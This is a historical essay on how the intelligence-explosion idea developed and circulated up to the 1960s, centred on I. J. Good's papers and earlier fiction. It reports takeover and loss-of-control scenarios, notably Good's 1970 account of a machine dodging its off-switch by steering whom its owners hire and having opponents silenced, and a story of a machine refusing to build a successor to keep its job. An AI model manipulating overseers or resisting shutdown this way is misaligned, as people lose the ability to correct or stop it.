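# How the Idea of an Intelligence Explosion Circulated in the 1960s

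## What is an intelligence explosion, and who had come close to the idea by 1960?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that begins once machines can design better machines. The name comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking and who wrote about the idea in several papers between 1959 and 1970. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, its successors would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. During the 1960s, writers of popular science, science fiction and speculation about extraterrestrial life took up versions of this idea. Several people had come close to it before Good.

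According to the design argument, a machine that is better than people at all intellectual work is also better at designing machines. On its own, this yields one improved machine. An explosion also needs each improved machine to be better at making the next improvement, a loop that writers now call recursive self-improvement. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, after fifty generations the latest machine is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. Machines that build better machines are therefore necessary for an explosion but don't guarantee one, and the generations must also come quickly.

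Three other ideas are often confused with an intelligence explosion. The simplest is that machines will outperform people. A machine could beat every human at chess, arithmetic and medicine while human engineers still made all the improvements to it.

Machine learning is also different from an intelligence explosion, because a learning machine gets better at whatever it practises, and unless it practises building learning machines, its improvement does not lead to better ones. The idea of a learning machine dates back to at least around 1867, when the economist Alfred Marshall read a paper on one to a Cambridge discussion club. Taylor and Dorin (2020) describe the paper in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines. In Marshall's imagined machine, a band joined any two wheels that turned together, and tightened each time they did so again. Few people can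 have known of the paper before it was published in 1994.

Another idea is that technology speeds up its own progress, because better tools help people make still better tools. This involves feedback, but the human inventors in the loop do not become any cleverer.

### Machines that succeed or outstrip people

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler forms, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. He argued that machines had advanced far faster than animals ever had. He wrote that we are "creating our own successors", and that people would eventually be to machines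 what the horse and the dog are to people. He ended the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine.

Butler's letter anticipates machines succeeding humans and, to some extent, the acceleration, but no machine in it designs anything. Butler wrote that the breeding of machines "will remain always in our hands", then partly retracted this a few lines later, conceding that machines might one day develop reproductive organs, since machinery already helped to make machinery. Even then, they would only be reproducing, not designing better machines. Human interest drives the improvement, and Butler expected the change to take ages. Butler developed the theme in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), which, as Taylor and Dorin recount, pointed out that few machines had been made without the help of other machines, and blamed people's material interests for the breeding of better and better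 ones.

Turing discussed the same prospect and expected it sooner. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, he argued that if any machine can be called a brain, then any digital computer can be. He thought that by the end of the century a suitably programmed machine would probably answer questions so well that listeners would find it extremely hard to tell from a person. He wrote a bolder talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), for The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, whose regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In it he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes this passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*,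 a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI.

Turing's account includes machine intellect and speed, which Butler's lacks, but no machine in the passage designs a cleverer one. Turing expected rapid progress because machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so they would improve through experience and discussion. Butler's influence here is documented, since Turing named *Erewhon* as the model for the takeover.

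In a 1958 memorial article on the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. The pace made it look as if humanity was nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage describes runaway change and a future that can't be foreseen, but it doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the essay that did most to tie the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence, acknowledged that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress.

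### Machines that build better machines

The missing design step appeared in the science fiction magazines. Taylor and Dorin's *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* traces it to S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), in which machines learn to design their own offspring and humanity dies out. John W. Campbell, an American writer who later became the most influential editor in science fiction, published "The Last Evolution" in 1932.

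Campbell set the story in the twenty-sixth century, when machines think for themselves and live contentedly with humans, who no longer work. Aliens invade with a ray that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. In a day, the machines build a new brain, F-1, that holds six centuries of science. F-1 burns out its own generators building F-2, which refuses to repair it because "my type is better". F-2 then builds a huge power plant and uses it to create a being of pure force. The first such being turns on F-2, which has to destroy it. The second grows and sends the aliens home, but too late to save humanity. Roal, one of the last two men alive, says that flesh needs thousands of years to advance a step, while the machine "overnight leaps ahead to new heights".

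Nobody before 1950 came closer in print to a chain of ever better designers working at great speed, and the failed sphere is a small parable about losing control of one's successor. Still, Campbell gave no reason why better machines should *keep* producing better machines. The machines in the story had been intelligent for generations without any explosion, and they began improving their designs rapidly only after an invasion. F-1 makes its discovery by following up a human hunch about hydrogen, and Campbell credits the last machine to the logic of machines "inspired by the leaping intuition of man". The process stops when the force-beings arrive. F-2 looks back over about 125,000 years in which they have multiplied to countless millions, and mentions no improvement on them. As Taylor and Dorin note, Campbell returned to the theme in "The Machine" (1935), where an alien people tell a thinking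 machine to make better versions of itself. That is very nearly an instruction to self-improve recursively, but Campbell was interested in what followed, as the pampered race loses its wits until the machine leaves for the race's own good.

*Amazing Stories*, which had first published *The Last Evolution*, reprinted it in March 1961, so a new generation of readers could buy it at a newsstand.

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) has a more sober version. Four giant robot brains, called the Machines, run the world economy. Mathematicians spent years calculating the design of a robot brain, then used that brain to calculate a more complicated one, and reached the Machines after ten such steps. By then no human could check the result in detail.

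This is the design loop in plain engineering terms, and no aliens start it. People control it throughout, choosing the goal at every step and stopping at ten. Asimov also insisted that the Machines were not all-round superminds, only far better than people at weighing enormous quantities of data. The loop is background that explains why nobody can audit the Machines, and Asimov drew no conclusion about where an eleventh or a hundredth step might lead. That may be why later readers have overlooked it. Muehlhauser lists the story among those about machine goals going wrong, not among the forerunners of the explosion. The story first appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction*, which Campbell edited. The two men knew each other well, but that does not show that Asimov got the chain of brains from Campbell.

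### Von Neumann's threshold

All these stories faced a reasonable objection. In 1891 the American author Wilford Hall, arguing for divine creation, wrote that no inventor expects a machine to evolve inventions more complex than itself. Von Neumann took this idea seriously in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He observed that it seems obvious that a product must be less complex than its maker, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and an automaton that builds another must contain a full description of it plus rules for assembly. But he noted that it seems just as obvious that living things descended from simpler ones.

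Von Neumann's solution was a design on paper for an automaton floating among a large supply of spare parts. Unit A builds any machine X when supplied with a coded description of X. Unit B copies descriptions. Unit C controls the other two. It has B make two copies of the description, has A use up one copy in building X, then attaches the remaining copy to X and releases the pair. If the combination A + B + C is given a description of itself, it reproduces. If the description also includes another device D, the combination makes D as well as a copy of itself. A random change to the part of the description that covers A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile, but a change to the part that covers D passes down to every later generation.

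Von Neumann concluded that there must be a critical size, probably millions of parts, below which each automaton makes something less complex than itself. Above that size, the process "can become explosive", with every automaton producing others that are more complex "and of higher potentialities than itself". He had put the same idea more cautiously in a 1948 lecture. Muehlhauser judges that in 1949 von Neumann "came very close to articulating the idea of intelligence explosion".

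Von Neumann's wording is close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. By "complication" he meant the potentiality to do things, so the later automata would be more capable as well as bigger. But his mechanism is different. Unit A builds whatever its description specifies, and descriptions change by accident; no automaton in the scheme works out a better design. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes on the theory, interprets the threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection, which fits the construction better. Natural selection can be extremely slow, so "explosive" probably referred to growth without a ceiling, not to fast growth. Von Neumann did want more capable machines, though. Taylor and Dorin argue in *From Idea to Reality* that he saw self-reproduction and evolution as means of producing automata complex enough to solve hard practical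 problems.

Von Neumann warned that these ideas would stay vague until someone defined complication properly. Popular science magazines were nonetheless discussing them by the mid-1950s. The book with the "explosive" sentence was not published until 1966, too late for Good to have taken the phrase from it.

### Computing around 1960

Existing machines were a long way from any of this. In the 1949 lectures von Neumann compared the human brain, with some 10 billion neurons, to ENIAC, then the largest computer, with about 20,000 vacuum tubes. A tube worked roughly 5,000 times faster than a neuron, but he estimated that the brain still outperformed the machine by a factor of about 200 in the same amount of time. He thought even this understated the brain's advantage, because what a system can do grows faster than its number of parts.

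By 1960 transistors were replacing tubes. A leading scientific computer such as IBM's 7090 filled a room, held about 150 kilobytes in its main memory and could do about 200,000 additions a second. Governments and large companies used such machines for payrolls, engineering calculations, weather forecasts and weapons research, and most users handed over a stack of punched cards and came back later for the printout. The grid-based version of von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton needed some 200,000 cells for a single machine and its description, more than any computer of the day could simulate. But smaller experiments did run. In 1959 and 1960 Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, used an IBM 704 in New York to evolve patterns of numbers that competed for space in the memory by playing a simple game called Tac Tix. Their play improved in several runs, but in at least one a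 parasite evolved and spoiled its host's progress.

Artificial intelligence was then a very young field. John McCarthy and three colleagues had coined the name in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their list of topics included self-improvement, which they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out, but they did not suggest that this could lead to runaway improvement. The early successes were narrow. A program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that played against itself until it could beat him, but it improved by adjusting the weights of board features that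 he had listed.

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s, seemed more promising. It was a machine built from simplified artificial neurons that could learn to tell one shape from another without anyone writing down the rule. In its basic form, an output unit receives signals x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, and fires if the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … exceeds a threshold. If the unit fires when it shouldn't, the machine lowers the weights on the signals that were active, and if it fails to fire when it should, the machine raises them. If any setting of the weights would sort the examples correctly, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

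In July 1958 the US Navy, which paid for the work, showed reporters an IBM 704 simulating a perceptron. After about fifty trials it had learned to tell cards with a mark on the left from cards with a mark on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the device's descendants to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their own existence. These predictions went far beyond what the demonstration had shown. But the perceptron looked something like a brain and improved without a programmer, which gave people who doubted that anyone could ever write out intelligence as a list of instructions a reason to think nobody would have to. It could not change its own design, however. Corrections changed the weights, while the number of units and the learning rule stayed as Rosenblatt had set them. Good's first paper on machines designing better machines, in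 1959, was titled "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata".

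## What did I. J. Good argue, and how did his view change?

Good came to the idea from codebreaking. He had a doctorate in pure mathematics from Cambridge when he arrived at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in May 1941. He worked under Turing for two years on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Zabell (2023) recounts in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* that Good learned from Turing to treat evidence as something that shifts probabilities, a habit he kept for life. He then joined Max Newman's section, which attacked German teleprinter messages with the electronic machine Colossus. After the war he spent three years at Manchester University and eleven at the government's codebreaking headquarters.

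Turing and Good played chess and Go together. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports that at Bletchley they also talked about computers, intelligent machines and an automatic chess player. Nobody recorded whether they discussed machines that design better machines. Good opened a 1962 chapter on artificial intelligence with Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines, which he thought had disposed of many philosophical objections, but he did not credit Turing with the idea of an intelligence explosion. He also did not cite Turing's 1951 talks in that chapter or in his 1959 IBM report.

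IBM was interested in Rosenblatt's perceptron and asked Good to lecture on its value. He did so on 17 December 1958 at the company's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. (Barrat dates the request to 1960, but the printed report of the lecture gives the 1958 date.) Good had also read *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), in which the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. Drawing on an interview Good gave in the 1990s, Barrat traces the 1965 paper to this interest in neural networks, which Good thought were as likely as programming to produce an intelligent machine.

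### The IBM report of 1959

Good was not very impressed by the perceptron. In his printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he passed on second-hand news that Rosenblatt had replaced his earlier mathematics with new work and then admitted that the new work was wrong too. Nobody had properly reported the experiments. The machine could tell left from right, but there was only a rumour that it could tell squares from circles. Good listed Rosenblatt's main contributions, beginning with the choice of a good name and the publicity that had brought in a $100,000 grant. He still thought mathematicians should work on networks of artificial neurons, alongside programs that played chess and proved theorems.

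Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or from about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. The human cortex's roughly five billion neurons were a reason to doubt his guess. But electronic units might soon run a million times faster than neurons, and engineers could select intelligently, while evolution had worked blindly and wastefully.

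On the last page, Good supposed that somebody had designed a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million. Its owners could then use it to design an even better one, and at that point an "explosion" would "clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

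Good also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He saw this as a reason to start simulating intelligence on ordinary computers straight away, because the work would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Von Neumann's 1949 lectures also described a critical size, but Good cited only a different paper of his, on making reliable systems from unreliable parts, and there is no evidence that he took the phrase from the lectures. Both men may have borrowed it from nuclear physics.

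Earlier in the lecture, Good had come close to the idea of recursive self-improvement in another way. He defined learning as modifying a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve. The method of modification is itself a procedure, so learning might improve it too, "and so on". He used this hierarchy to guess at what the layers of the cortex do, but did not connect it with the machines on the last page.

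### From a lizard to a baby Newton

Good's next version appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas". Good conceived the book and was its general editor (Banks 1996, *A Conversation with I. J. Good*), so he had no sceptical referee to satisfy. The chapter is the most playful and most doubtful of his texts on the subject.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained why he thought the last stretch to genius would be short. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved creatures in human form. The main problem was therefore perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a baby would cost many times more, but spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate the machine,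 explain to it how it was built, and have it design a bigger and much more economical successor. Explaining to the machine how it was built, a step absent from the 1959 report, brings the scheme nearer to recursive self-improvement.

He predicted "an explosive development in science", and explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. So at this stage the explosion he described was in scientific knowledge, caused by machine intelligence. In the same note he cites a page of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for 1951, which suggests that he had been considering the idea since well before the IBM lecture.

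Much of the chapter is about living with such machines. Good thought they would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease and unemployment by designing efficient low-grade robots, so they would have to compensate by making useful political and economic suggestions. He thought people would accept the advice if it was sensible and came from boxes impressive enough to confer status. He preferred that there eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join together. "This is a possible route to world government," he wrote. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

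This optimistic forecast assumes a great deal about what the machines would want. Good treated motivation as a solved problem, or nearly so. To the objection that machines feel neither pleasure nor pain and so cannot have motives, he replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. His reply answers whether a machine can pursue an aim, but doesn't explain why the Russian and American machines should both have aims that a merger would serve.

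He was more careful about whether machines might hit a limit. He thought they might turn out to be fantastically useful for finding information, translating and writing uninspired music, but never get beyond that. In a note he considered one possible reason, that a brain above a certain size could have insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries do when they grow too large. He found it more plausible that human brains are limited because a head can't grow much larger without making its owner top-heavy, and because neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise. Neither limit need apply to a machine. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, and if there was one, he hoped specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

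In a bracketed note at the end of the chapter, the editor raised a different difficulty, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, which now seems a poor choice, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

### The argument of 1965

Good soon presented the idea in two talks. He gave the first in October 1962 at a conference on biological communication at the Neuropsychiatric Institute of the University of California, Los Angeles, and the second in January 1963 in the artificial intelligence sessions of a meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). He finished a written version, which is the best-known statement of the idea, in April 1963, within about a year of the chapter with the baby Newton. He amended it slightly in May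 1964 and published it in 1965 in the annual *Advances in Computers*.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Barrat interprets this to mean that only better thinking could save people from the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. That is a reasonable guess, though Good mentioned only the problems created "by microbes and men" in the passage on what the machine would be worth.

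The argument takes up a single paragraph. Its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
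5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 1 is a definition, so nobody can dispute it, although one can doubt that anyone will ever build such a machine. Step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 is a little less secure than it looks, because a large team with good tools would presumably have designed the first machine, and a machine can outdo any one person without outdoing a thousand engineers working together. Good could have replied with a point from his 1962 chapter, that machines could communicate far faster than human committees and so act as one. Several copies of the machine might then outdo the team.

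The proviso in step 5 changes Good's position on control. In 1959 he had wanted people to give the machines the right aim. Now he expected a machine to explain how to control it, but people could rely on its explanation only if its designers had already made it well disposed and honest. Barrat says that people who quote the paragraph often leave the proviso out.

Good considered an objection from a science fiction story he did not name, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied, as he had to a similar worry in 1962, that the machine could instead improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This answers the objection about motives, but a machine that grows by acquiring equipment has to wait for somebody to make and pay for it, and is likely to grow more slowly than one that only has to think of a better design.

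Another objection came from B. V. Bowden, a physicist who had sold early computers for the British firm Ferranti. On television in August 1962, Bowden said there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. A speaker at the IEEE meeting said something similar. Good conceded that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if anyone could build one, a machine costing twice as much "could exhibit ultraintelligence". He took Bowden's joke as evidence that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion.

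The reply depends on the claim about cost, and Good gave little support for it. His best support is a remark later in the paper that most of the struggle would lie in building a machine as intelligent as an ape. If apes and people are close in intelligence, and ordinary people and geniuses closer still, then someone who can build a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person can nearly build one as intelligent as Newton. But the definition in step 1 requires a machine that far surpasses every human being, including Newton. The short last stretch of evolution, from apes to people, provides no evidence about intelligence beyond that of the cleverest person, because evolution never produced it.

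Good then estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. The machine must be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain", and he suggested a megakeynes, or a million times as much. That is £100,000 million million, more than 100,000 years of world output at the time. Simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars, but he doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes, about £100 million. Even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!"

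This is partly a joke about research grants, but it also makes the serious argument that so large a benefit would justify the expense even if the chance of success were tiny. The phrase about the sign undermines that argument, because if the machine is as likely to destroy a megakeynes of value as to create one, the expected value is zero, however large the possible benefit. The case for spending the money then depends on how likely a good outcome is compared with a bad one, and Good gave no odds in that passage. He mentioned that the human race might become redundant, then went on to other ethical problems, such as whether the machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it when it became obsolete.

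Vinge quotes Good's judgement that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In the earlier chapter Good had guessed 1978, twenty-two years before the limit he set in the more formal paper.

### The machine he had in mind

Little of the paper, which runs to almost sixty pages, is about an intelligence explosion. Good believed that designers of an ultraintelligent machine would have to understand more about the brain or about thought, and he set out to take "more of the magic out of the brain". He started from Hebb's theory of cell assemblies, in which neurons that often fire together become bound into a group, so that exciting part of the group sets off the rest. On this theory, having a particular idea in mind consists of the activity of such a group. Good modified the theory to emphasise "subassemblies", smaller groups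 that the brain could reuse in many assemblies, and assumed some central control.

Good applied this to memory and meaning. People trying to recall a name think of clues, much as a library user gives a list of index terms. Good argued that the brain must check its memories against the clues all at once, since neurons conduct too slowly for it to go through the memories one by one. A recalled memory then suggests further clues that confirm it, which is why people are often certain of a name that took them a long time to find. He thought meaning was a form of economy, in that readers remember what a passage meant and forget its wording because the meaning takes less room.

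The machine Good had in mind was a huge artificial neural network that would learn as a child does, through reward and correction, with an ordinary computer attached for logic and arithmetic. It would have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. He suggested giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and the network would learn by improving the tuning. Until such a machine existed, he expected people working very closely with computers to perform the best intellectual feats, and he thought their results might attract large grants by 1980.

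None of this applies to what would happen after the first machine, as Good acknowledged. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Subassemblies might help people reach step 1 of the argument, but they don't support step 4.

### Does a better designer lead to an explosion?

We can test step 4 with simple arithmetic. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine needs 12 months to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. The design times are then 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and their total never reaches 24 months, however many machines there are.

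If capability doubles with each generation, the eleventh machine passes 100,000, just within the two years. In a second case, the schedule is the same but the improvements shrink. The second machine gains 40 points, and each later gain is half the previous one.

| Generation | Months to design | Months elapsed | Capability if it doubles each time | Capability if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
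| First machine | – | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 12 | 12 | 200 | 140 |
| Third | 6 | 18 | 400 | 160 |
| Fourth | 3 | 21 | 800 | 170 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 22.5 | 1,600 | 175 |
| Sixth | 0.75 | 23.25 | 3,200 | 177.5 |
| Limit | – | 24 | none | 180 |

Every machine in the last column is a better designer than the one that made it, as step 3 requires, and the generations come faster and faster. Yet capability never reaches twice its starting value. Steps 1 to 3 are true in both cases, so they aren't enough to establish step 4.

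The cases differ in how hard the next improvement is for the machine that attempts it. Suppose the time a machine needs to double its capability equals the work required divided by the machine's ability, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If the work stays the same while ability doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and there is an explosion. If the work doubles along with ability, capability doubles every 12 months, a fast but steady rate. If the work quadruples each time, the doublings take 12 months, then 24, then 48, so progress slows even though each machine is more capable than the one that designed it.

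Good defended several of his premises. He argued that somebody could build the first machine, and he answered the objection that a machine might refuse to cooperate and Bowden's objection about cost. He did not defend the premise that the machines' ability to find improvements grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them. He came closest in his 1962 discussion of a ceiling, where he mostly gave a reason to think that machines need not stop where human brains do. That allows for an ultraintelligent machine but does not show how far or how fast its successors would go. He used the word "unquestionably" of the explosion in science in 1962 and of the intelligence explosion in 1965, but the 1965 paragraph adds no argument for this premise.

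Later writers have treated Good's paragraph as the founding statement of the idea. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument that each generation of machines creates more intelligent ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes Good's paragraph at the start of a long study of the growth that comes from reinvesting intelligence, and classes the question as an open problem.

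### Who holds the switch

By 1970 Good was a professor of statistics in Virginia and worried more about control. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he surveyed the past and future of computing, divided computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and repeated that an ultraintelligent machine would probably come within a few decades. He proposed "press-button peace", a scheme of computerised international cooperation that recalls his United Nations oracle. He also asked why people could not simply switch the machine off, a question his earlier papers had not addressed.

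*AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints his answer. The machine could advise its owners to hire older men with no fear of losing their jobs to run it, and to pay them generously. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

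At the start of this story, the machine's only power is that people follow its advice. In 1962 Good had looked forward to a machine whose suggestions people would accept because they were sensible and came in an impressive box. Eight years later, he described a machine that escaped control because people were willing to take its advice. The story depends on people failing to notice a pattern in the advice, or noticing too late, and a more suspicious government might choose the operators itself. But Good is still right that whether a switch is a safeguard depends on who operates it.

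Good called for an association to consider the implications, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He argued that even a small chance of the machine coming soon was enough reason to start, because the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad". This was the megakeynes argument again, but uncertainty about whether the effects would be good or bad now strengthened it, since a possible catastrophe justifies discussion as much as a possible windfall does, though it is a poor reason to build the machine quickly.

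Good considered the worst case, in which machines took over and humans died out. The machines' society would continue in a complex way, apparently with nobody there to be interested. If machines cannot be conscious, this would be "only a zombie world". Good gave such a world a utility of zero. He preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he thought those societies had negative utility.

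Good remained hopeful about the machine despite his worry about control. In 1982 he was still willing to consider building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems on which designing an ethical machine depends. Like his 1965 proviso, this idea relies on getting an honest answer from a machine whose ethics nobody has yet settled.

### Survival or extinction

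Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years, told Barrat after Good's death in 2009 that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The evidence is a short biographical note that Good wrote about himself, in the third person, in 1998. In it he recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, noted that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

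The note keeps Good's argument for an explosion but reverses his judgement of the result. He already knew of the danger, having named extermination as a possibility in 1959 and said in 1965 that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. But he had since lost his confidence that rival nations would cooperate. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines meeting at a summit and agreeing to become one. When Virginia Tech reissued the opening of Good's paper in 2005, the first sentence still had the word "survival".

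## How did the idea reach readers of popular science and speculation about the future?

Good's best-known paper appeared in an annual for computer specialists, where few other people are likely to have seen it. But he also wrote a lot for general readers. *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (Good, 2003) includes an anthology of speculation, a string of articles on extraterrestrial life, several pieces for the weekly magazine *New Scientist* and a column for the journal of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs.

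### An anthology of partly-baked ideas

In 1958 Good suggested in IBM's research journal that somebody should start a periodical called *Half-Baked Ideas*. Alan Mayne offered to help edit it, and Marvin Minsky, who had co-written the Dartmouth proposal, told Mayne that a book would be easier to organise. Finding a publisher took until late 1960. Heinemann published the book in London as *The Scientist Speculates* (Good, Mayne and Maynard Smith, 1962). An American edition soon followed, then a paperback and a German translation in 1965 and a French translation in 1967.

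The book holds 123 pieces, some a single sentence long. Good thought it "often better to be stimulating and wrong than boring and right". He explained that a partly-baked idea has a "bakedness" of less than one, possibly less than zero, and that a negatively baked idea must be shorter than one word. Contributors included the physicists Eugene Wigner and David Bohm, the novelist Arthur Koestler, and the science fiction writers Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov.

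Good's own chapter on artificial intelligence, the one with the baby Newton, takes up seven pages. He began with the objection that a lay reader was most likely to have heard, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought this was becoming less convincing now that computers could play draughts and prove simple theorems. His example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The usual school proof draws a line down the middle, but the machine's proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image. The two equal sides swap places and the angle between them stays the same, so the triangles match and the base angles are equal. Good presented this proof as better than the programmers would have thought of. It is elegant, but the Greek mathematician Pappus had given it some sixteen centuries earlier, so it is weak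 evidence of original thought.

From there, Good went on within two pages to discuss both a machine that designs its own successor and an explosion in science. In the sceptical note that closes the chapter, Mayne suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields because they could draw clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language.

Good's chapter was easy to take as a joke. It sits in the section on sociology, economics and games, a few pages before a note on robotic croquet. In the next piece, Oliver Selfridge, an American pioneer of machine pattern recognition, proposed that because unemployment is harder than most jobs, the unemployed should be paid so well that people would give up half their income to have work. An American physicist who reviewed the anthology in January 1964 complained of affectation and triviality but enjoyed several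 pieces. Good's chapter was not among the three he named as favourites.

Science fiction readers heard of the book too. P. Schuyler Miller reviewed it in the December 1963 issue of *Analog*, in an essay titled "PBI", for "partly baked ideas", according to Author Wars' *Analog Science Fact -> Science Fiction, December 1963*, an entry in an online catalogue. *Analog* was the renamed *Astounding*, still edited by John W. Campbell, who had written about machines building better machines thirty years before. Nothing shows whether Campbell read Good's chapter or whether Miller mentioned it.

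The anthology also put Good in touch with people who mattered to the later history of the idea. Minsky and Selfridge handled many of the American submissions, including most of those the editors rejected. Donald Michie, Good's wartime colleague and later the founder of machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, advised at the start. Because all three worked on the book, they probably at least knew of the chapter.

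### Could a machine match a mind at all?

Good's two-page article "Logic of man and machine" appeared in *New Scientist* on 15 April 1965, the same year as his paper on the ultraintelligent machine. It addressed the more basic question of whether a machine could ever be as intelligent as a person, and *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (Toon, 2016) describes it as a reply to the common view that none could. Good was responding in particular to the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had argued in 1961 that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel proves that minds are not machines.

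Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of finite lists of axioms and of rules for deriving theorems from them. Anyone can turn such a system into a program, F, that prints its theorems one after another. For any consistent system that contains ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a true statement, G, that F will never print. A person who understands the construction and believes that F is consistent can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that the person can do something no machine can.

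In *Human and Machine Logic*, a note first published in 1967, Good (2003) replied that Gödel's construction is a recipe, C, that a second computer can follow. Given the program F, that computer can use C to produce the Gödel sentence G, as the person did. It can then add G to the axioms to get a stronger program, F₁, apply C again to get F₂, and so on. The person can beat any one of these programs, but Good called the victory hollow because the second computer could replace the person.

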